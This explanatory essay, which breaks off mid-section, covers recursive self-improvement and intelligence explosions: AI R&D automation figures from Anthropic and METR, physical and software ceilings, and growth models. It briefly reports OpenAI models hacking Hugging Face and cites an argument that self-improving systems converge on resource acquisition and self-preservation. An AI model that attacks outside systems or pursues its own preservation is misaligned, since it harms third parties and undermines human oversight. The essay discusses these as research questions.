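# Where an accelerating AI's growth in intelligence would stop, and whether humans could stop it

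## What does it mean for an AI's growth to accelerate, and for it to stop?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. If this makes AI progress sharply faster, the result is called an intelligence explosion. Researchers disagree about whether one will happen, how far it would go and whether people could stop it. For decades they could argue only from thought experiments, but they now have some data because the companies that build the most capable models use those models in their own research.

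The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in an extract on Bookmate).

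This argument establishes less than its conclusion. Even if a machine better than any engineer could design a better machine, it doesn't follow how much better that machine would be, how long the design would take, or whether the next machine could do the same. If each successor gains half as much as the one before (1, then ½, then ¼), the total gain never passes 2, however many machines there are. Good also had the explosion start when a machine surpasses every human, but the feedback loop can start much earlier, while people still do most of the work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for all such loops, including those whose gains quickly fizzle out. In this sense, the process has already begun, and the open question is how strong it is.

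### One turn of the loop

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of an AI laboratory between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and efficiency gains, and build datasets. According to Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, most progress comes from a fairly plodding routine of scaling up some part of a working system, fixing what breaks, and scaling again.

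Suppose a lab has a model M1 and wants a better one, M2. A researcher suspects that a different filter on the training data would help. She describes the goal to M1, and agents running on M1 (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools) write the filter, train small models with and without it, and report the difference. Other copies of M1 grade outputs and build practice environments in which M2 will train. One company employee at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used AI to generate about a thousand such environments. The researcher and her colleagues then decide which results to believe and what goes into the main training run. The lab trains M2, tests it and uses it internally, often before releasing it to the public. M2 is then used to help build M3. The time from one system to its improved successor is the generation time.

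M1 is much better at some of these steps than at others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026 from the company that makes the Claude models, has figures for several of them. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives a model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 managed roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code has, so nobody should read it as a speedup of real training.)

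Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

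The models look weakest at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, picking them because the human's choice had room for improvement. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

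### What grows, and along what curve

Capability is what an AI system can do, as measured by the tasks it completes. It has no natural unit, so researchers measure it indirectly. A common measure is the time horizon, used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Clark gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, not that the model runs for 12 hours.

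Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles its compute and also halves the arithmetic needed for a given result, its effective compute rises fourfold, though this doesn't measure how much more capable its AI becomes. Better software can feed the loop without new chips. An explosion that ran on software improvements alone, with the stock of chips fixed, would be a software intelligence explosion.

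Exponential growth doubles at a fixed interval. Start at 1, double every year, and the values run 2, 4, 8, 16, reaching 128 after seven years. In faster-than-exponential growth the doublings themselves come faster. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the value is 2 after twelve months, 4 after eighteen and 8 after twenty-one, and all the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, fit in before the end of the second year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to do that; the equation would stop fitting at some earlier point. (Growth can also outrun every exponential without ever going vertical.)

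S-shaped growth is hard to tell from exponential growth at the start. If the yearly doubling is given an upper limit of 100, using the standard logistic equation, the values run 2.0, 3.9, 7.5, 14, 24, 39, 56, then level off towards 100. After three years the value is 7.5, compared with 8 under exponential growth, a difference that the noise in any real measure of capability would hide. The inflection point, where the yearly gain begins to shrink, comes in the seventh year, at 50. The limit of 100 is the ceiling, the highest level this growth process can reach, and the long flat stretch near it is a plateau. A plateau need not be final, since a new method can start a new curve with a higher ceiling.

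"Acceleration" here means that doublings come closer together. Exponential growth adds more every year but doesn't accelerate in this sense, because its doubling time stays constant. According to Anthropic, the time horizon now doubles about every four months, down from seven. That is acceleration, but a switch from one steady rate to a faster one is far short of the curve that goes vertical.

### Three ways for growth to end

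Growth can stop because it meets a limit. Anthropic's essay describes several possible limits, including that more compute and data might not produce research judgement at all, or that chip factories and power grids might not keep up. The AI's builders can also stop its growth. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its models hacked the startup Hugging Face, a pause Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Or an outside force can stop it, such as a government ban or a sudden loss of electricity. A chip shortage counts as a limit if factories can't make more chips, but as an outside force if a government blocks deliveries.

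The cases differ in who can undo them. A company can reverse its own pause, and a government can repeal a ban. Nobody can remove a physical limit, though a new method can get around a limit that applied only to the old one.

Knowing the limit beforehand would change the case for stopping growth deliberately. If a laboratory knew that its methods would reach their limit at a level its staff could still supervise, a pause would sacrifice a lot and prevent little. If it knew that the ceiling lay far above that level, people would have to stop the growth before the systems reached it, and the speed of growth would determine how long they had. Anthropic argues that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. That lead would be small if the ceiling were low, because the company that kept going would soon reach it, but a high ceiling could make both the lead and the temptation to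 break the pause enormous.

A government deciding whether to force a halt has the same problem, with less access to the data. At present nobody has the knowledge needed to solve it. Toner and colleagues found no consensus among the experts at their workshop on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. They add that new data may not settle the question, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

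### How far the loop had closed by late 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company's R&D Automation Index rates its AI research tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at or above AL3, where AI does large chunks under close direction. None of the measured areas had reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

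A share of the work is also not a speedup. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the whole would finish about 1.35 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the parts of a process that haven't sped up cap the pace of the whole. Anthropic has run into it. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and human code review became a bottleneck. Agents there spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

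So the better measure is how quickly the models themselves improve, and Anthropic's position on this changed within three months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below that threshold, at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

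METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic by then. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved on a composite of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI assistance alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one.

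The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, though the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

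On 10 November Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner reports that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because a single model can fall short of the threshold even if the overall trend meets it. But Anthropic no longer holds its August position that there was no doubling, and the public can't inspect the basis for the forecast that replaced it.

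Clark notes that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. Early that month, OpenAI published an update on its work towards automated research, according to Ghaffary. It also aims to have an AI researcher model by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes it as saying it is "making strong progress" towards that.

Anthropic says that AI does much of the work there and that people still direct it. METR also found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would slow progress over the next twelve months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports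 that METR has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the eleven weeks.

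## What limits could end the growth, and how far away are they?

METR saw no major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the following twelve months. Growth must eventually stop, though, because there is only so much energy and matter to build computers from. Physics sets an upper limit that is simple to calculate, but growth could stop far below it. The limit therefore doesn't help a laboratory or a government predict where growth will end.

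### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which an intelligence explosion might level off, running roughly from the highest to the lowest:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to find things out, and it could lose a game that starts unfairly, as a perfect chess player might if it began without its queen.
- Intelligence per unit of resource has limits too. With the best possible algorithms and hardware, a system in our solar system would still have the energy of one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy.
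- The hardware paradigm may cap growth earlier. The best possible silicon chip may do far less computing per joule than physics allows.
- So may the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network might waste most of its compute in comparison with some method that nobody has invented.
- Training data may lack what a system needs to learn. People never write down much of what they know, such as how dough should feel, or why one particular office does things in an odd order.
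- The starting system may have some flaw that stalls the climb before any of these other ceilings matter.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a process that shows how growth could stall early. A program that speeds up other programs is run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the next 3%, and after a few more it finds nothing left to change. It ends up about 24% faster, however long it runs, because it only looks for the kinds of speedup its programmers thought of.

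Writers sometimes assume, without argument, that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Ord objects that growth might level off well below those limits, in which case these models describe a system no one will ever encounter.

### How much computing a joule can buy

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. For example, when an AND gate outputs 0, its inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which, as *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains.

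*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, uses this to estimate a limit on the energy efficiency of AI hardware. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. Allowing a little for intermediate steps brings the total to about 10. At that rate, a joule can power at most 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Chips performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule when the note came out, which left room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

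Today's kind of silicon chip would reach its limit much earlier. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in modern processors, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They started from the energy needed to switch one transistor, which they put at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A transistor that used only Landauer's minimum would flip at random from heat, so a reliable one needs perhaps ten to a hundred times more.

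They then estimated that a bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which around a tenth switch in each operation. Control logic and other overheads could raise the number that switch from 30 to as many as 3,000. Combining the two ranges gives between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

Wires lower the estimate further. A chip must charge its wires to move a signal, and the capacitance per centimetre of wire has barely changed in one or two decades. With wires and leakage current included, the central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. Ho and colleagues aimed for accuracy within a factor of ten, but their ranges for the individual inputs are wider than that.

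Silicon's energy efficiency can still improve by a little over two factors of ten, and Landauer's limit lies nearly four more beyond that. The comparison is slightly inexact because one estimate uses 4-bit numbers and the other 8-bit. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, the rate Ho and colleagues cite for graphics chips, silicon would reach its ceiling after about 21 years and a successor would reach Landauer's limit after about 58. AI that designs chips could shorten both periods.

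Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to reversible computing, because a reversible gate keeps enough information in its output to reconstruct its inputs and so erases nothing. In principle, a computer built from such gates could pass 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, but no one has a good estimate of what its limit would be. Ho and colleagues leave such designs out of their estimate because they would require substantial changes to the devices.

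The limits above apply to the computation done per joule, but an AI industry could also use more energy. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. Raising that share a hundredfold, and the world's energy capture about 3,000-fold with solar power on Earth, would increase the energy available to AI by roughly five factors of ten. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another nine. After that, Ord notes, expansion is slow, because the volume a civilisation can reach at a steady speed grows with the cube of time, which eventually falls behind any exponential.

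### The room left in software

The limit on software improvements matters most for a software intelligence explosion, but it has the weakest estimate. It can't be derived from the laws of physics, so Davidson and colleagues estimate it by comparing AI training with human learning.

Cotra estimated in 2021 that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and adulthood. Davidson and colleagues projected that training a future "GPT-6" would take 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that training compute grew from GPT-4 by the same factor as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. (Their "GPT-6" was a projected amount of compute, not the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.) If a FLOP in training were as useful as one in a brain, the human would be learning 100,000 times more efficiently than the AI. That suggests better software could make AI training at least that much more efficient.

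The brain isn't the best possible learner either. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, take in a lot of poor material, and have to coordinate through language. Evolution found the brain's learning methods by blind search and had to build them out of cells. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that brains can't reuse one set of connections in many places, as neural networks do. They also note that if the trade-offs found in AI systems apply to brains, a brain would learn best from roughly 10,000 times more data than a lifetime contains. Davidson puts the gains beyond the human level at 4 to 12 further factors of ten, which brings the total to 9 to 17 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 13.

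The "4 to 12" range in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is based on people's guesses. In a comment on the paper, a co-author explained that he had interviewed various people about how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's level and had others review the results. He called the estimates of these limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range he had used in the model.

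The estimate of five factors of ten below the human level looks firmer, but it depends on the imagined GPT-6 being about as capable as a person. If a system trained with 10²⁷ FLOP were already that capable, the gap would shrink to three factors of ten. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of natural selection that shaped the structure of a newborn's brain. Human engineers may be able to supply an equally good starting structure, but nobody has shown that they can. MacAskill and Moorhouse also report that AI models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, but this isn't independent confirmation, because it's the same calculation from the same inputs, and MacAskill co-wrote both papers.

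| Source of growth | Room left, in factors of ten | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 (9–17) | comparison with human learning, plus interviews |
| Better chips, present silicon technology | about 2 | energy cost of switches and wires |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 in total | minimum energy for erasing a bit |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 | share of electricity and solar potential |
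| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | about 9 more | energy output of the Sun |

On these figures, better software alone could multiply effective compute by 10¹³. Improving chips up to Landauer's limit would raise the total to 10¹⁹, making more chips on Earth would raise it to 10²⁴, and using the whole Sun would raise it to 10³³. The low and high estimates for software differ by a factor of 10⁸, which is larger than the entire estimated gain from better chip design, about 10⁶.

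MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective compute grew about ten-million-fold between GPT-2, which wrote grammatical text that meant almost nothing, and GPT-4, which could answer sophisticated questions about law and science. A further 10¹³-fold increase would be nearly two more jumps of that size. We don't know whether each would bring as large a gain in ability.

Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Ord argues that performance on other tasks may level off however much compute the system has. Software efficiency could then reach its ceiling while the system still does worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

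### Problems that more computing doesn't solve

Some limits come from the problem itself and apply to any solver. Yampolskiy points out that computer scientists have solved checkers completely, so a more intelligent player couldn't improve on the solution. Other problems have no general solution, such as the halting problem of finding a method that can determine, for any program, whether it will ever finish running.

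Many more problems are solvable in principle but would take too much computation in practice. For example, if a program has to try every possible selection from a list, each item added to the list doubles the work. A thousand times more compute would then allow only about ten more items. The full 33 factors of ten, which would require all of the Sun's power, would allow about 110 more.

Yampolskiy concludes that some classes of problem will never have more than approximate solutions, and that better solutions will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. He assumes that no fast exact method exists for these problems, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Even if none exists, his conclusion about hardware is too strong. Delivery companies, for example, plan routes with approximate methods, and a better method can improve those routes more than a faster computer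 can.

Chaotic systems set another kind of limit, because small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, each additional twenty days of forecasting requires measurements about a thousand times more precise. A better computer can't make up for missing measurements. Ord says other agents are also hard to predict. A trader who works out a system's forecast can act differently because of it.

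Some knowledge also takes time to gather. A trial to test whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, unless someone finds a substitute measure that doctors trust. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than drug development or high-energy particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. AI research falls between these, since its experiments run on computers but can still take a lot of compute and time.

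These limits would not keep AI systems near the human level. People also face uncomputable problems, unpredictable weather and slow drug trials, and they usually perform far below what the limits allow. Wiedermann, whose argument Yampolskiy reports, thinks future machines will never solve a higher class of problem than people can, but will solve the same problems much faster and more reliably. Those advantages alone could keep people from supervising such machines effectively.

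### Could the loop defeat itself?

Yampolskiy also collects arguments that self-improvement must fail for internal reasons. The boldest is that no program can make itself more capable. If a program that can't solve some problem X could rewrite itself into one that can, the argument goes, the rewriting would count as part of its solution, so the original program could solve X after all, which is a contradiction.

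People who can't beat a chess champion have written programs that can, which would be impossible by the same reasoning. The argument reaches a contradiction only because it uses "can't solve X" to mean both that a program can't solve X now and that it couldn't after any amount of further work.

Mahoney's result, which Yampolskiy also reports, is sounder. If a program improves itself in isolation, anyone who has the first version and the number n can reconstruct the nth version by running the process. Writing down n takes only about log n bits, so a million generations add roughly 20 bits of information to the program. An isolated system therefore can't discover large numbers of new facts about the world. But a program can become more skilled without gaining much information. A short program that knows only the rules of chess can become very strong by playing itself for a long time. Besides,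 the real process isn't isolated, because laboratories feed it data, experimental results and human judgement at every step.

Some of the more mundane obstacles seem more likely to matter. Small bugs that do no visible harm can pass from one generation to the next and build up until they break something, much as mutations do. A system also has to judge whether its successor is better, and there may be no clear answer if one candidate is stronger at chess and another at poker. Nobody has a good test for intelligence far above the tester's own. A system might also become too complicated to understand itself as it improves. Any of these could slow or stop the process. Yampolskiy doesn't estimate at what level of intelligence that would happen, but he thinks the upper bounds are probably still very far away.

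### What runs short first

Growth would require new power stations long before it reached Landauer's limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the largest training runs could grow by another factor of about 10,000 before power and other limits stopped them, probably well within a decade. At the 4.5-fold annual growth they gave for recent years, that would take about six years.

If someone solved the power problem, the next limit could be chip production, scarce data or the time signals take to move around the hardware. That time depends partly on the speed of light. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres per tick at the clock speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, so engineers can't spread out a processor's parts without adding delay.

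Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how the pace of building infrastructure could hold back progress in software. In his model, a capability becomes usable only when the infrastructure supplies the compute it needs. He assumes that reaching a far stronger AI ("ASI") takes 100 times as much effective compute as reaching a broadly competent one ("AGI"), and that the amount available grows by about 28% a year. Both numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

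In one of his scenarios, software alone would get from AGI to ASI in 11.8 years. If the world has eight times the compute AGI needs when the software reaches AGI level, the infrastructure stays ahead of the software's needs and the interval is still 11.8 years. With only twice the compute AGI needs, his equations give about 15.6 years. With three quarters of what AGI needs, AGI itself arrives more than a year late, and ASI takes another 18 years.

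A faster software explosion would run into this constraint sooner. Burtsev's quickest scenario covers the same distance in less than half a year, during which the infrastructure grows by only about 12%, so nearly all of the hundredfold increase would have to be in place at the start. How far a fast explosion goes therefore depends a good deal on how many data centres already exist when it begins. Fast explosions may still be possible, because better algorithms could reduce the compute required.

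Some constraints cap the speed of growth without capping its level. Ord expects the most important to be the generation time, which probably can't fall to zero. He sketches an explosion in four phases, numbered 0 to 3. In phase 0, people do the research and progress is exponential. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work, the generation time shrinks towards machine speed, and growth becomes faster than exponential. In phase 2, the generation time reaches its minimum, and progress is exponential again but with a much shorter doubling time. In phase 3, the curve flattens as it approaches its ceiling.

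For example, suppose software efficiency doubles with every turn of the loop and a turn can't take less than a month. Once the loop gets down to one month, growth stops accelerating but continues at one doubling a month, so the 13 factors of ten in the table (about 43 doublings) would last three and a half years. An observer who saw the growth rate stop rising at the end of phase 1 might think the explosion was over when most of the increase in capability was still to come.

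### Do all paths lead to the same place?

Yampolskiy proposes that if intelligence has an upper limit, all self-improving systems will eventually become the same program, an idea he calls RSI Convergence Theory. He argues that systems with different initial designs will all reach the limit and then shorten their code to run faster, until each is the smallest program with the maximum ability. He expects this program to resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that would choose perfectly in any situation if it had infinite computing power. If all systems did end in the same state, people could learn a lot about that state without knowing how the systems would reach it.

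In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a shorter paper with the same theory, Yampolskiy adds that the systems' goals would also converge, because almost any system benefits from acquiring resources and preserving itself.

In the text he presents it as a hypothesis from a thought experiment, although he calls it a theorem in a heading. He says systems might not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs reach the maximum, or if the systems specialise in different environments.

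The step from speed to size is also flawed, because short programs aren't generally fast. A program that tries every possible solution in turn can be only a few lines long yet take longer than the age of the universe to finish. A system optimizing for speed would often choose longer code. The claim about goals has a similar flaw, since two countries may both want oil for opposite purposes.

Ord's list suggests a more basic objection. Convergence theory describes systems that have reached the highest possible intelligence, but an explosion might stall earlier, at a limit set by its own hardware, methods or data. One laboratory's systems might run out of useful training data while another's, built on a different principle, kept improving until they hit some other limit. The two would then have plateaued at different levels and with different weaknesses. On this view, nobody can predict where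 a system will end up from the theory of perfect intelligence. They would have to know which limit it will hit, and that depends on details of the system that may not exist yet.

In Burtsev's model, growth could resume even after a real plateau. In his standard version, the productivity of research falls as (1 − x/X)², where x is capability and X is the frontier of the current research paradigm. Halfway to the frontier, the same effort yields a quarter of the original progress. At 90% of the way it yields 1%, and growth would seem from outside to have ended. If somebody then finds a new architecture that doubles X, the system is only 45% of the way to the new frontier, and the same effort yields 30% of the original progress. Burtsev says X isn't a final ceiling for AI, and he expects that a series of breakthroughs could produce several bursts of growth.

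The convergence claim may still hold in the very long run. If growth keeps restarting, it would reach each higher ceiling in turn, until the same physical laws limited all surviving systems. But that final limit could be far above the level by which people would want to have decided whether to stop.

### From a bound to a forecast

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the ceiling is a useful guide to how many doublings to expect, if someone has no idea where the software plateau lies and considers every doubling up to the ceiling equally likely to be the last. If the ceiling is 13 factors of ten away, or 43 doublings, the average is about 21 or 22 doublings, an improvement of a few million-fold. There would also be about a one-in-ten chance that growth ends within the first four or five doublings, after an improvement of no more than about twentyfold.

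In their scenario for a strong software feedback loop, algorithms improve a billion-fold over a decade, compared with a thousand-fold without the loop. A billion-fold, or nine factors of ten, is the bottom of the range that Davidson and colleagues give for the software ceiling. The scenario would therefore fit under most of the estimated limits, so the limits can't determine how likely it is.

The weak part is the assumption of equal chances. Physics gives no reason to spread the probability evenly over the doublings, and several of Ord's ceilings are a reason to put more of it on the early ones, because a system reaches the limits of its data or its paradigm before it reaches Landauer's limit. But a new method might raise any of those lower ceilings. A better calculation of the energy needed to erase a bit would not help us judge how likely growth is to stop early, because the same upper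 bound is consistent with growth that stalls after four doublings and growth that continues for forty.

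## Can models of self-improvement tell whether growth will run away or fade?

Economic models of self-improvement start with the current rate of AI software progress and project whether each doubling will take less time than the last, rather than estimating an upper bound. Better software is like adding AI researchers, which speeds up progress, but the easy discoveries run out, which slows it down. Whether growth accelerates or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

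### The standard model

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. Several recent models start, as Ord explains, from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive it is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by about 29% each time A doubles.

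With a fixed number of human researchers, growth would keep slowing down. But if AI does the research, L grows along with A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA, where C is the stock of chips. Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With the chips held fixed, δC^λ is a constant. A then increases at a rate proportional to A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β, so its percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises, and A goes to infinity at a finite date. If λ is smaller than β, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

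The ratio r = λ/β has the same threshold and is easier to estimate. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is because, if research labour grows at a steady rate g, the extra researchers raise the growth rate of A while new ideas getting harder to find lowers it. These effects balance only when A grows at (λ/β)g.

The threshold between fading and runaway growth is 1 for both p and r, and papers use the letter r for both, but they are different numbers. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, p is 1.3 and r is 2. Here r always means λ/β.

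If λ stays at 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months, a β of 0.5 gives an r of 1.2, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. A thousandfold improvement then takes 3.7 years, by which time doublings take only three months, and growth in the model becomes infinite after about seven and a half years. If β is 0.7 instead, r is 0.86 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so the thousandfold improvement takes seven years. The two cases look much alike at the start, with the first three doublings taking 17 months in the first case and 19 in the second.

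Growth that fades in this model never stops. At β = 0.7, A grows in the long run as the tenth power of time, which is slower than any exponential but eventually passes every level. As Ord points out, diminishing returns of this kind can't produce a plateau because the equation has the same form at every scale, so a plateau appears only if the modeller adds one.

Growth can be fast even as it fades. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson work through a case with r = 0.7 in which software doubles in the first month after AI takes over all the research. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With r = 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the one before, and the whole series would take less than three months unless r fell first.

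These examples leave out duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With λ at 0.6 and the same r of 0.7, each doubling would take only about 20% longer than the one before. So r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ.

### What past research implies about r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In one of Forethought's rougher examples, the typical computer algorithm became 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year. Dividing gives an r of 4.

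Estimates of r from AI itself are mostly lower. For image recognition, Forethought cites a median of 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. It adjusts these figures upwards because they cover only the efficiency of training. Gains from fine-tuning and from running models faster could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities could plausibly double it again. Forethought's best guess is 1 to 4, which it cuts to 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed, because past software progress may have depended on growing computing power. Whether r exceeds 1 therefore depends heavily on adjustments that nobody has measured.

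*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other estimates of the same ratio. Erdil and colleagues (2024) used computer chess, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) used both computer vision and language models.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | language models, mainly the cost of running them |
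| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | language models |
| Forethought | none given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with chips fixed | several fields, with adjustments |

Only one of the measured ranges lies entirely above 1. All these estimates also count research effort mainly in people, though the laboratories bought far more chips over the same years, and the ranges don't include the error this may cause. If the extra chips accounted for much of the progress, doubling the researchers alone would have achieved less than the estimates imply.

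### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for chips. They could keep working if careful thought can replace experiments.

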